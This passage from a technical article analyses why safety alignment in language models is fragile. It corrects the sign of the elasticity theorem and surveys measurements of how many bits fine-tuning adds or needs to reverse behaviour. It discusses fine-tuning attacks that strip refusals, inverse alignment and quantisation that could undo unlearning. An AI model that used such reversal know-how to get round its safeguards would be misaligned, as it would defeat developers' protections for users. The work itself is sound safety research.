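Under these assumptions, the theorem states that the normalised rates $\gamma_1$ for pretraining and $\gamma_2$ for alignment satisfy

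$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(-k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad \frac{d\gamma_1}{dl} < 0, \qquad \frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} > 0.$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". As new data arrive, the model should compress the pretraining data slightly better and the alignment data worse, and the change for the alignment data should be about $k$ times as large.

In the December 2024 version, Ji and colleagues gave both derivatives a positive sign. They also defined the normalised rate as $\log M$ minus the rate, which makes higher values better, although the text still called smaller values better. Under that definition, the theorem implied that new data make both old datasets easier to compress. The 2025 version reverses the definition and gives the two derivatives opposite signs.

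### What elasticity is supposed to explain

Ji and colleagues define inverse alignment as training an aligned model on a dataset much smaller than the alignment dataset, so that it ends up arbitrarily close to the pre-alignment model. In their formal definition, a model has elasticity if an "algorithmically simple" operation and a dataset that small can bring it back to within a fixed distance of the pre-alignment model.

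Elasticity is related to reversal cost, but its definition limits the number of examples, whereas reversal cost counts the bits needed to describe the change. The definition sets no limit on the length of the description, although the phrase "algorithmically simple" suggests a short one. It also requires the model to return close to where it started. A fine-tuning attack can succeed without that, for instance by producing a fluent assistant that complies with harmful requests and is quite unlike the base model.

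The strongest version of the argument is that alignment would be fragile even if every alignment algorithm worked perfectly. If pretraining used a thousand times as much data as alignment, any later disturbance would change the average fit to the alignment data a thousand times as much as the average fit to the pretraining data. The content of the new data would hardly matter, which could explain why even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards. In the abstract of the published paper, Ji and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning damages alignment much more than it damages what the model learned in pretraining, possibly by orders of magnitude. They also warn that people could return carefully audited open models to their earlier state at very little cost if good enough methods of inverse alignment appear.

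The paper compares the two datasets to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair applies the same force to both, and the softer spring stretches further. The volume of a dataset plays the part of stiffness, and the change in the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model and the dataset plays the part of stretching. This divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The resulting formula is

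$$F \propto |D_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{D_i}\right).$$

In this analogy, pretraining is a stiff spring and alignment is a soft one. When Ji and colleagues introduce it, they conjecture that elasticity leads models to resist alignment, but in their conclusion they call this a core assertion that their findings support.

### A simpler proof of the inverse proportion

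Suppose a code uses the distribution $q$. Let $L_1(q)$ and $L_2(q)$ be the average code lengths for a pretraining response and an alignment response. Before the new data arrive, there are $k$ pretraining responses for every alignment response, so the quantity to minimise is

$$k L_1(q) + L_2(q).$$

The shortest code for any collection of data uses the actual frequencies in that collection. The best $q$ is therefore the mixture $(k p_1 + p_2)/(k+1)$, which is also the distribution that the theorem gives the model when $l = 0$. At a minimum, a small step in any direction leaves the total unchanged, apart from terms that are much smaller than the step. For any small perturbation,

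$$k\,dL_1 + dL_2 = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad dL_2 = -k\,dL_1.$$

This is the inverse proportion, with a constant factor of exactly 1. The argument does not require a Pareto distribution or independence between the datasets. The algebra in the 2025 proof is consistent with it, because the expression for the weighted sum of the two changes is proportional to $l$ and so is zero at $l = 0$.

Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as the main limitation of their theory and call for empirical studies of the true distribution. The inverse proportion would hold whatever distribution those studies found.

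The check also shows that the "orders of magnitude" difference comes entirely from dividing the same number of bits by datasets of different sizes. With $k = 1{,}000$, adding 1 bit to the average alignment response saves 0.001 bits on the average pretraining response. There are a thousand times as many pretraining responses, so the total bits saved equal the total bits added.

A ring held between two posts, with a spring on each side, is a closer analogy for this than two springs joined end to end. Springs joined end to end both lengthen when pulled, while $L_1$ and $L_2$ must move in opposite directions. The 2025 version deals with this mismatch by considering only the absolute value of each change. If someone moves the ring slightly from its resting point, one spring gains as much energy as the other loses. The ring also doesn't tend to move towards the post with the stiffer spring, because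 the two forces balance at the resting point. Similarly, a model at the joint optimum doesn't tend to return to its pretraining distribution.

### Which dataset gets worse

The equation $dL_2 = -k\,dL_1$ does not determine which of the two code lengths rises. The 2025 proof addresses this with a separate calculation of the pretraining change, and that calculation contains the error.

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the masses of a response in the pretraining and alignment data. If the masses in the new data are independent of these, only their average matters, and it equals 1. The effect of the first small amount of new data is then

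$$\frac{dL_1}{dl} = \frac{1}{k+1} - \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{X_1}{kX_1 + X_2}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over responses. For large $k$,

$$\frac{X_1}{kX_1 + X_2} \approx \frac{1}{k} - \frac{X_2}{k^2 X_1}.$$

The proof keeps $1/k$ and drops the second term, which looks negligible beside it. But $1/k$ nearly cancels against the $1/(k+1)$ in the formula above, leaving only about $1/k^2$, and the dropped term is just as large. Without it, $dL_1/dl$ comes out as $-1/(k(k+1))$, so the code for pretraining data appears to get shorter. With it,

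$$\frac{dL_1}{dl} \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[1/X_1] - 1}{k^2}.$$

This is positive, because the average of $1/X_1$ exceeds 1 whenever the masses vary around an average of 1. For the Pareto distribution the results are

$$\frac{dL_1}{dl} \approx \frac{1}{(\alpha^2-1)\,k^2}, \qquad \frac{dL_2}{dl} \approx -\frac{1}{(\alpha^2-1)\,k}.$$

Under the theorem's assumptions, a small amount of new data therefore makes pretraining data harder to compress and alignment data easier to compress. Both changes have the opposite sign from those in the theorem.

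The December 2024 proof omits the same term. It gives $\alpha^2$ as the limit of $k$ times the pretraining change divided by the alignment change, but its own formulas for the two changes give $\alpha^2 - 1$. Restoring the omitted term gives $-1$, which agrees with the simpler proof.

A small example confirms the direction without any approximation for large $k$. Suppose every mass is 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability and independently in each dataset, and let $k = 10$. Responses then fall into four equally common kinds. The last column shows how fast the log-probability of each kind changes as $l$ grows from zero, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

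| Pretraining mass | Alignment mass | Mass in the mixture | Change in log-probability per unit of $l$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | +0.091 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.59 | +0.063 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 | −0.026 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 | −0.030 |

Weighting each row by its alignment mass gives an average change of +0.0203 nats on the alignment data. Weighting by pretraining mass gives −0.00203 nats on the pretraining data, one tenth as much and in the opposite direction. If we drop the term that the published proof drops, the pretraining figure becomes +0.0091 nats, which has the wrong sign and is more than four times the correct size.

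The alignment data compress better because unrelated data act like noise spread evenly over all the responses. They make the mixture's rare responses more probable and its common ones less probable. The mixture already fits the pretraining data closely, so this evening-out makes that fit slightly worse. The mixture fits the alignment data badly, and the alignment responses that take the most bits to encode are those that are common in alignment but rare in pretraining. These responses take fewer bits once the noise makes them more probable.

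### The content of the new data

Ji and colleagues introduce independence as an assumption made without loss of generality, but the direction of the effect depends on it. If we keep the masses of 0.5 and 1.5 and the ratio $k = 10$, and change only what the new data contain, the initial changes in log-probability are:

| New data | Alignment data, nats per unit of $l$ | Pretraining data, nats per unit of $l$ |
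|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to either dataset | +0.0203 | −0.0020 |
| More alignment data | +0.0451 | −0.0045 |
| More pretraining data | −0.0045 | +0.0005 |
| The reverse of the alignment data | −0.0045 | +0.0005 |

In the last row, responses that are common in the alignment data are rare in the new data, and vice versa. This row matches the one above it only because of the masses chosen for the example. In every row, the alignment change is ten times as large as the pretraining change and has the opposite sign. Data volume determines this ratio, but the direction of each change depends on the content of the new data. New data can therefore make the alignment data harder to compress, as Ji and colleagues claim, but only if the new data resemble pretraining or contradict alignment.

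As pretraining data grows relative to alignment data, $k$ increases and the alignment change shrinks roughly as $1/k$, although the ratio of the two changes grows. In the example with unrelated data, increasing $k$ from 10 to 100 reduces the alignment change from 0.0203 to 0.0032 nats. The formulas in the published proof shrink in the same way. The blog post *ACL 2025 Best Paper* nevertheless concludes that alignment becomes more brittle as pretraining grows, because $k$ grows with it. Ji and colleagues likewise present their experiments on the volume of pretraining data as consistent with the theorem. More pretraining data might still make alignment more fragile, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

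The amount of alignment data doesn't help explain fragility either. For independent Pareto data, the total change in the alignment code length is approximately proportional to $l/k$, which equals $|D_3|/|D_1|$, so the size of the alignment dataset cancels out. The theorem therefore does not imply rebound, which is Ji and colleagues' term for the tendency of more deeply aligned models to return to their pretraining distribution faster.

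### How little a joint code can forget

The changes in these examples are small, and this is true of joint codes in general. After new data arrive, the old mixture still makes up a fraction $(k+1)/(k+1+l)$ of the new one. No response's probability can fall by more than that factor, so its code can lengthen by at most

$$\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{l}{k+1}\right) \text{ nats},$$

whatever the new data contain. Take $k = 130$, as for Olmo 3, and suppose the new data amount to a tenth of the post-training data, or about 4.5 billion tokens. The code for any response of up to $d$ tokens can then lengthen by at most 0.0011 bits. In the earlier example, the reply "I cannot help" took 0.55 bits after fine-tuning on refusals. An increase of 0.0011 bits would make almost no difference to it, even if all 4.5 billion tokens contradicted it.

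Real safeguards can fail after far less training than that, so the theorem cannot explain their fragility, even with its signs corrected. This is partly because its trees contain responses without the prompts that led to them. A real model's reply depends on the prompt, and most web text provides little evidence about how an assistant should answer a dangerous request. For such a request, we should compare the alignment examples and new examples that deal with similar requests, not whole datasets. A few contrary examples could then outweigh the alignment data even in a joint code, but the trillions of tokens of pretraining would contribute little to that effect.

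### Training in sequence

The larger problem is that ordinary fine-tuning uses only the new data, rather than refitting the model to all the data it has been trained on. In the analogy of the ring and springs, neither of the old springs is still attached.

A model trained in this way also generally starts away from the joint optimum, because post-training has moved it towards the alignment data. In the extreme case, it fits the alignment data perfectly, so $L_2$ is at its minimum and $L_1$ is not. The relation $k\,dL_1 + dL_2 = 0$ then no longer holds.

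Suppose such a model, with masses of 0.5 or 1.5 as before, moves a tenth of the way towards unrelated new data. Its average log-probability falls by 0.003 nats on the alignment data and rises by 0.028 nats on the pretraining data. Both changes are in the direction that Ji and colleagues predict, but the pretraining change is now about nine times as large as the alignment change. The calculation does not use the volume of pretraining data. The fit to alignment gets worse because it starts out perfect, and the fit to pretraining improves because unrelated data even out the model's probabilities.

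If the model continues to train on the same data, it will end at the distribution of the new data, which need not be the pretraining distribution. The numbers are only an illustration, because gradient descent on a neural network does more than mix two distributions. They still show that some movement towards the pretraining distribution is possible without any elastic force, so an experiment that finds such movement does not by itself confirm the theorem.

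### A test with volume held constant

There seems to be no published critique of the proof, and the main correction so far is the change of signs that Ji and colleagues made themselves. They also report that cost kept them from following elasticity through all of pretraining and alignment in their experiments, and that they do not yet know how much training data it takes for elasticity to appear.

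Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, extend the theory to individual training examples. They take the spring formula to mean that the pretraining distribution pulls on the model with orders of magnitude more force than the alignment data does. This does not follow from the analogy, because two springs joined end to end carry the same force and the stiffer one stretches less.

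Their experiment is still useful because it keeps the amount of new data constant. They took about 15,000 harmless instruction-following examples and measured the gradient each produced in an aligned model. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, 3,000 with gradients near the median, or 3,000 chosen at random. The attack success rate is the share of 520 harmful requests that led to an unsafe answer.

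| Model and examples | Attack success rate | KL divergence from pretrained model | KL divergence from aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, median gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, median gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

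Before fine-tuning, the rates were 2.1 per cent for Qwen and 3.2 per cent for Llama. The examples with the largest gradients did the most damage and left the models closest to their pretrained versions. Each model had the same volumes of pretraining, alignment and new data in all three runs, so differences in volume cannot explain the results.

Bach and colleagues interpret the examples with large gradients as points where fine-tuning undoes what alignment changed. They found some support for this in parts of the final layer, where large gradients pointed slightly more towards the pretrained weights than median gradients did, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41. They found no such effect in the middle layers, and they describe the evidence as preliminary.

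They also found that many examples with large gradients called for very short answers, such as a category label, whereas the aligned models tended to write at length. These examples may move the model further only because they fit its usual style so badly. Bach and colleagues report that limiting the size of each gradient was not enough to prevent the damage, which suggests that the examples differ in more than how far they move the weights.

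## How many bits fine-tuning adds

We can use a two-part code to work out when a behaviour is worth keeping only if we know how many bits it occupies. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured quantities of this kind in real models. For models of about 7 billion parameters, most results lie between a few thousand and a few tens of millions of bits, less than 1 per cent of what such a model can store. However, the studies count different things, and they measure the bits needed to add a behaviour, which may differ greatly from the number needed to reverse it.

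### Excess description length

In the earlier example of a prequential code, three batches took 100, 60 and 40 bits as they arrived, and the final model could encode all three in 90. Some of that 110-bit difference may be memorisation, because the final model has already seen those batches. Donoway and colleagues leave memorisation out by testing the final model on new examples from the same source. They define excess description length (EDL) as

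$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*),$$

where $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the number of bits the model needs for the answer $y_i$ to prompt $x_i$ just before it trains on that example. $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the average number of bits the final model needs for a new answer. If each new batch in the example took 35 bits, the EDL would be 200 − 105 = 95 bits. The other 15 bits of the difference helped only with the training data.

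EDL behaves like the number of bits needed to learn a rule, called $K$ in the previous sections, rather than the total number of bits the rule saves. Suppose a model needs 6 bits to encode each of the first ten refusals, learns the pattern from them, and needs 0.5 bits for each refusal after that. The EDL is 10 × (6 − 0.5) = 55 bits, whether the dataset contains 100 refusals or 10,000. Over 10,000 refusals, the rule saves about 55,000 bits.

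Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is at least zero on average if no training step is expected to make the model worse on new data. Overfitting can break this condition and make EDL negative. EDL also depends on the optimiser and the learning rate, so two measurements are comparable only if the training was similar.

A low EDL doesn't show that fine-tuning used little of the model's capacity. In one of their toy models, 1,000 multiple-choice questions have four options each, and the answers are assigned at random. Each answer takes 2 bits to encode, so the whole set takes 2,000. The final model still needs 2 bits for each new answer because there was no pattern to learn, so the EDL is zero, even though the model may have memorised all 2,000 bits.

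Another toy model, hypothesis collapse, shows how a single example can make a large difference. A learner starts with 1,024 equally likely rules and sees an example that fits only one of them. The learner had given the example's answer a probability of 1/1,024, so the answer takes 10 bits to encode, and afterwards the learner knows the rule. A pretrained model may be in a similar position if it already has the needed skill and only has to learn which of its skills to use.

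Donoway and colleagues overstate how much a yes-or-no answer can reveal about the rule. They write that the mutual information between an answer and the rule can be as large as $\log_2 m$ for $m$ rules, even when the answer has little entropy. But mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either variable, so a yes-or-no answer supplies at most 1 bit on average. An answer can carry 10 bits of surprise, but only if it had a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring. Their conclusion is safer for language models, where an example is usually a whole written answer. At 2.5 bits per token, a 100-token answer carries 250 bits, enough to pick one rule out of a vast number.

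### Eliciting and teaching

Fine-tuning elicits a capability if the model already had it in some form, and otherwise teaches it. The two can look the same because a model may fail a test in either case. Donoway and colleagues propose to tell them apart by how EDL grows with the amount of data.

Suppose that knowing the right rule makes each answer 5 bits shorter. In the eliciting case, one rule covers every question and a single example reveals it. In the teaching case, there are ten rules, each covers a tenth of the questions, and the model learns each rule the first time it comes up. The average EDL per example is then:

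| Training examples | Eliciting, bits per example | Teaching, bits per example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The eliciting figure falls from the start, because every example after the first is redundant. The teaching figure rises at first, because each new rule makes more of the earlier surprises useful for predicting new answers. After 50 examples, the total is 5 bits for eliciting and about 48 for teaching.

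Learning a format can obscure this distinction. A model that has to answer "The answer is 12" instead of "12" saves many bits as soon as it learns the opening words, long before its arithmetic improves. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the tokens that contain the answer. The same problem would arise with refusals, which often begin with stock phrases. A model could learn the phrases from a few examples without learning which requests to refuse.

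Donoway and colleagues preview experiments on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B, which has 1 billion. The predicted patterns appeared in arithmetic and reasoning tasks. When the researchers shuffled the answers at random, EDL fell to nearly zero, as expected. The best evidence that the patterns depend on prior knowledge comes from first teaching a model a skill such as multiplication. A task that had looked like teaching then looked like eliciting, and the information it needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

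*Bits That Count*, which appears to be the full account of these experiments, extends them to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. It reports that when a model already has a capability, a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large part of its best performance. Teaching a capability the model lacks to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information.

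Counting trained parameters gives a similar result. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports experiments that trained a few randomly chosen parameters and left the rest fixed. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent of it. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take 1,600 bits and 10,000 take 160,000, or 20 kilobytes. Choosing the parameters at random helps keep the description short, because a sender can transmit the random seed instead of a list of positions.

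A few examples can elicit a skill that a model already has but fail to teach it to a model that lacks it. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 greatly improved reasoning in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. With the same examples, the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved only slightly or got worse.

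### The shortest program for a task

EDL describes what a particular training run taught a model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues look instead for the shortest set of instructions that gets a model to perform a task, however anyone found them. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

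Here $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model, and $\text{score}_T$ is its average score on the task. In practice the program is a Python script, including any text, training data or weights it contains. Standard software libraries and the computing time spent finding the program don't count towards its length. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

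Nobody can compute this minimum exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and kept the best score they found at each length. The shortest programs use prompts. Each contains a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and uses the model itself as the code that compresses them. Medium-length programs contain compressed training data. They decode a batch, train the model on it and move to the next, much as in a prequential code. The longest programs contain a finished adapter, and in some, training also chose the adapter's ranks and numerical precision to save bits.

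With these methods, a program of 4,358 bits raised Olmo 3 32B's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, to 72.2 per cent. That is 545 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph of plain text. Without such a program, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent. On English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures how closely translations match a reference.

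Higher scores took far more bits. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4 per cent on GSM8K with a program of about 1.2 million bits, so gaining the last 6 percentage points made the program about 275 times as long. This matters for safety, where a behaviour has to be much more reliable than 72 per cent.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared models before and after post-training. Before post-training, Olmo 3 7B needed a program of 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million bits on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Afterward, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. Post-training had in effect moved most of the program into the weights. Part of the drop may simply be due to the post-training data, which included training examples for both tests.

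These lengths are upper bounds, and some are probably loose. The pretrained SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, close to the 48 billion bits that all its weights take up at 16 bits each. This may show only that none of the shorter methods matched full fine-tuning, not that the model needed billions of bits of new information about school mathematics.

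### How much an adapter can hold

An adapter's file size limits how much it can store, but training may not be able to use all of that space. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much training can use. They trained adapters on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a set of 2,048. A random token takes 11 bits to encode, so a sequence takes 704. The sequences have no pattern, so if a model can encode one in 604 bits, training must have stored 100 bits about it. Tan and colleagues added more sequences until the total number of bits stored stopped rising, and took the highest total as the adapter's capacity.

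On a small model with 2.2 million parameters, the results after their longest training runs were:

| What training could change | Trainable parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 adapter, all layers | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Rank-5 adapter, MLP layers only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Rank-1 adapter, all layers | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Rank-8 adapter, attention layers only | 37,000 | 2.03 |

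Adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. Adapters on the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, held about 1.5 times as much as adapters of the same size on the attention layers, which combine information from different positions. Capacity therefore depends on where an adapter is placed as well as on its number of parameters. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports a similar limit for knowledge from text. Adapters of higher rank held more, but the performance of each fell beyond a certain point.

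The figures were similar for rank-1 adapters on real language models, at 2.5 bits per parameter for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.0 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Both figures were still rising when training stopped, so they are lower bounds. At 2 bits per parameter, the rank-1 Llama 3 adapter described in the background section would hold about 6 million bits, though its file is 48 million bits. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model, with about 40 million parameters, can hold at least 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes.

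Ordinary fine-tuning may use very little of an adapter's capacity. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 sums of three-digit numbers. The adapter could probably store over 4 million bits, but after supervised fine-tuning it held about 193 bits of information specific to those examples. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces the better ones, it reached the same accuracy and held about 57. Neither figure includes what the adapter learned about addition in general.

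Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, differed most on answers the model would not have produced by itself. Tan and colleagues planted secret codes in the training data, which the model could learn only by storing them. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92 per cent of the information in two-digit codes. GRPO stored none, because the model rarely guessed a code correctly and so rarely received a reward. If aligned behaviour works the same way, reinforcement learning can strengthen responses the model already gives sometimes, but will do little to install new ones.

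Storage limits also don't fully explain when adapters fail. Donoway and colleagues report that adapters do worse than full fine-tuning once EDL passes a certain number of bits per trainable parameter. The threshold was above 1 bit in teaching, close to the capacity that Tan and colleagues measured, but only 0.01 to 0.1 bits in eliciting. An adapter that could store 2 bits per parameter is unlikely to have run out of capacity at 0.1, and Donoway and colleagues leave the reason for the lower threshold open.

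### The same data in different base models

An adapter's capacity is the amount of information it could hold, but only some of its content may affect behaviour. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) measured how much does. They compressed each trained adapter to several sizes, loaded each version back into the model and checked how much of the improvement from fine-tuning remained. The behavioural rate is the size of the smallest file that keeps 90 per cent of the improvement on new examples, divided by the number of values in the original adapter. For example, if fine-tuning lowers the loss from 1.0 to 0.6, the compressed adapter has to reach a loss of 0.64 or lower.

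The rate depended on the base model as well as the data. For the same mathematics dataset, it was 0.41 bits per value on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, or roughly 16 million and 41 million bits across the adapter's 40 million or so values. Labelling items in financial reports had the lowest rate of three tasks on six of the seven base models, but mathematics had a lower rate on Qwen2.5-7B.

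The model with more mathematical training needed more bits, possibly because the rate measures how many bits it takes to keep 90 per cent of each model's own improvement. A model that already knows the subject may have only small, scattered corrections left to learn, and these could be harder to compress than one large change. The number of bits needed for the behaviour in a dataset depends on the model being fine-tuned. In the two-part code, more knowledge of a subject does not always make $K$ smaller.

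The size of the change in the weights was also a poor predictor of the change in behaviour. David and colleagues compressed an adapter to about 1 bit per value in two ways. One method reproduced the weights slightly more accurately but kept only 3 per cent of the improvement, while simple uniform rounding kept 86 per cent. The first method had saved bits by deleting rows of the adapter that had small values but were important for behaviour.

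A better predictor was how far one could shrink the whole update. Let $\alpha_{90}$ be the smallest factor by which one can multiply the update and still keep 90 per cent of the improvement. Coding each value in 1 bit also shrinks the update, by a factor $\gamma$. David and colleagues found that

$$R^* \approx \frac{\alpha_{90}}{\gamma},$$

where $R^*$ is the behavioural rate. If an update still works at 0.3 of its size and 1-bit coding shrinks it to 0.6, the rule predicts 0.5 bits per value. Across 42 adapters on five base models, the typical error was 0.068 bits, although David and colleagues had already measured those rates when they formulated the rule.

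As with coarse rounding, a behaviour that survives heavy shrinking may still not survive a fine-tuning attack.

David and colleagues also found a case where compression removed a behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems that had the correct final answers but worked solutions taken from other problems. Its score on GSM8K fell from 77.6 to 23.7 per cent. After they compressed the adapter heavily, the score rose to 82.9 per cent, higher than before the fine-tuning. Much of the damage came from the few directions in which the adapter changed the weights most, and compression made those changes smaller.

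Simply scaling down a reduced version of the adapter also recovered most of the accuracy. This shows that an update can take far more bits to store than to reverse. The adapter's file held many millions of bits, but the instruction to use it at a fraction of its strength is very short for someone who has the adapter separately from the base model. The result concerns bad mathematical reasoning that the researchers introduced on purpose, and a refusal might be spread differently across an adapter.

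### Rounding the weights

Developers often store a finished model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, which is called quantisation. A model can lose much numerical precision and still retain what it knows. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found in *Physics of Language Models* that language models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even with weights rounded to 8 bits.

Fine-tuning updates tolerate even coarser rounding when compressed separately from the base model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss a 2024 method by Liu and others that stores the difference between a pretrained and a fine-tuned model in about 1 bit per parameter, with little loss on the tasks tested. This figure overstates the information that fine-tuning adds, though Vergara-Browne and colleagues write that it understates it. For SmolLM3, 1 bit per parameter comes to 3 billion bits, while the largest fine-tuning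 dataset in their study takes up only 30 million, so a program that contains the dataset and trains on it is a hundred times shorter than the stored difference.

Rounding the fine-tuned model as a whole is riskier. Suppose the rounding step is 0.01 and post-training moved a typical weight by 0.0001. A change that small would push about 1 per cent of the weights past a rounding boundary, and those would jump by a whole step. The rest would round to the same value as in the pretrained model. The average change is the same as before rounding, but it is now concentrated in that 1 per cent of weights. The behaviour survives only if those jumps still add up to the right effect.

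The same arithmetic applies to unlearning, which trains a model to lose dangerous knowledge. This training often has to keep weight changes small to avoid harming other abilities, and the smaller the changes, the more of them rounding erases. If rounding did bring back the knowledge or remove a safeguard, the reversal would take very few bits to describe, because the whole instruction is "round every weight to 4 bits". It would also require no further training and no intention to attack the model.

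The measurements above don't show how often this happens. David and colleagues kept the base model in 4-bit form throughout and compressed only the adapter, and their tests covered mathematics and other tasks where success means a better score. A developer who wants to know whether a safeguard survives quantisation has to test the quantised model.

### Is there enough room for alignment?

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits. The table compares this capacity with the measured number of bits that fine-tuning adds to models of about this size.

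| Quantity | Bits | Share of 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Better translation, Olmo 3 7B | 3,992 | 0.00003% |
| Best maths score found, pretrained Olmo 3 7B | 5 million | 0.04% |
| Maths adapter at its behavioural rate, Qwen2.5-7B | about 16 million | 0.12% |
| Best instruction-following score found, pretrained Olmo 3 7B | 25 million | 0.18% |
| Maths adapter at its behavioural rate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | about 41 million | 0.29% |
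| Estimated capacity of a rank-16 adapter | 80 million | 0.57% |

A substantial change in behaviour typically requires around ten million bits, which would take up about 0.07 per cent of the model. If the model has spare capacity, aligned behaviour would fit easily even if it required ten times as many bits, so lack of room alone is unlikely to explain why alignment is fragile.

The comparison doesn't show that a given model has spare capacity. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, point out that full fine-tuning creates no new storage, because it writes into the same bits that already hold the model. Tan and colleagues had already trained their small model on Wikipedia text, yet full fine-tuning could still store 3.95 bits of random data per parameter, slightly more than the 3.83 bits that an earlier study measured in models trained from scratch. Fine-tuning can evidently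 reuse capacity that pretraining has already used.

In a model that already stores as much information as it can, 10 million bits of alignment would have to replace about 0.07 per cent of the contents, and later training could replace those alignment bits.

### Adding a behaviour and reversing it

Most of these experiments tested mathematics, translation or instruction following, where a higher average score means a better model. A safeguard also has to work on rare and deliberately misleading requests, and a model that refused only 72 per cent of harmful requests would be easy to misuse. If the last few points of reliability require as large an increase in bits for refusals as they did for mathematics, a robust safeguard could take up hundreds of times as many bits as a rough one.

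Savings in code length can also come from something other than the behaviour a developer wants. Chlon and Huang prove that the average saving equals the information stored about the particular question, plus a correction to the model's general expectations, minus a loss from imperfect use of the stored information. A model that has merely learned to refuse more often would save bits on every refusal in the data through the correction, without having stored anything about which requests are harmful.

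A shorter code does not necessarily mean better behaviour either. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) compares a rank-32 adapter with full fine-tuning on conversations that follow a multi-step procedure. The adapter reached a lower loss on new conversations, 0.81 against 0.89, or about 1.17 bits per token against 1.28. But the model with the adapter followed the procedure less well, because it predicted the early turns accurately but did worse on the late ones, which depend on what has happened so far. In the experiment with 29 reasoning examples, the smaller Qwen models also got better at predicting new solutions while their own reasoning barely improved or got worse.

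None of these figures measures how many bits it would take to reverse fine-tuning, which is what matters most for durability. If a few thousand bits are enough to elicit good mathematics from a pretrained model, a similar number might be enough to elicit refusals, because web text contains many examples of people declining requests. It contains even more examples of people answering them, so a post-trained model may still be capable of both behaviours, and a few thousand bits might be enough to make it answer again.

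Researchers could test this with Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition by taking answering harmful requests as the task and finding the shortest program that reaches, say, 90 per cent on it, first using the pretrained model and then using the aligned one. The length for the aligned model would be an upper bound on the number of bits needed to reverse post-training, and the difference between the two lengths would indicate how much harder post-training had made the task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest a related use, estimating how much easier a harmful task becomes when a developer releases a model's weights, but leave it to future work.

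## Experiments on whether models return to their pretraining behaviour

To support their elasticity theory, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models in one direction and then trained them back. Training back was easier than training forward in every comparison they report, and models that had seen more alignment data lost their aligned behaviour faster. However, the researchers did not measure how close the models came to their pretrained versions, and simpler explanations fit the results at least as well. Later studies found that a model's behaviour can return to its old level while its output distribution does not.

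### Training forwards and backwards

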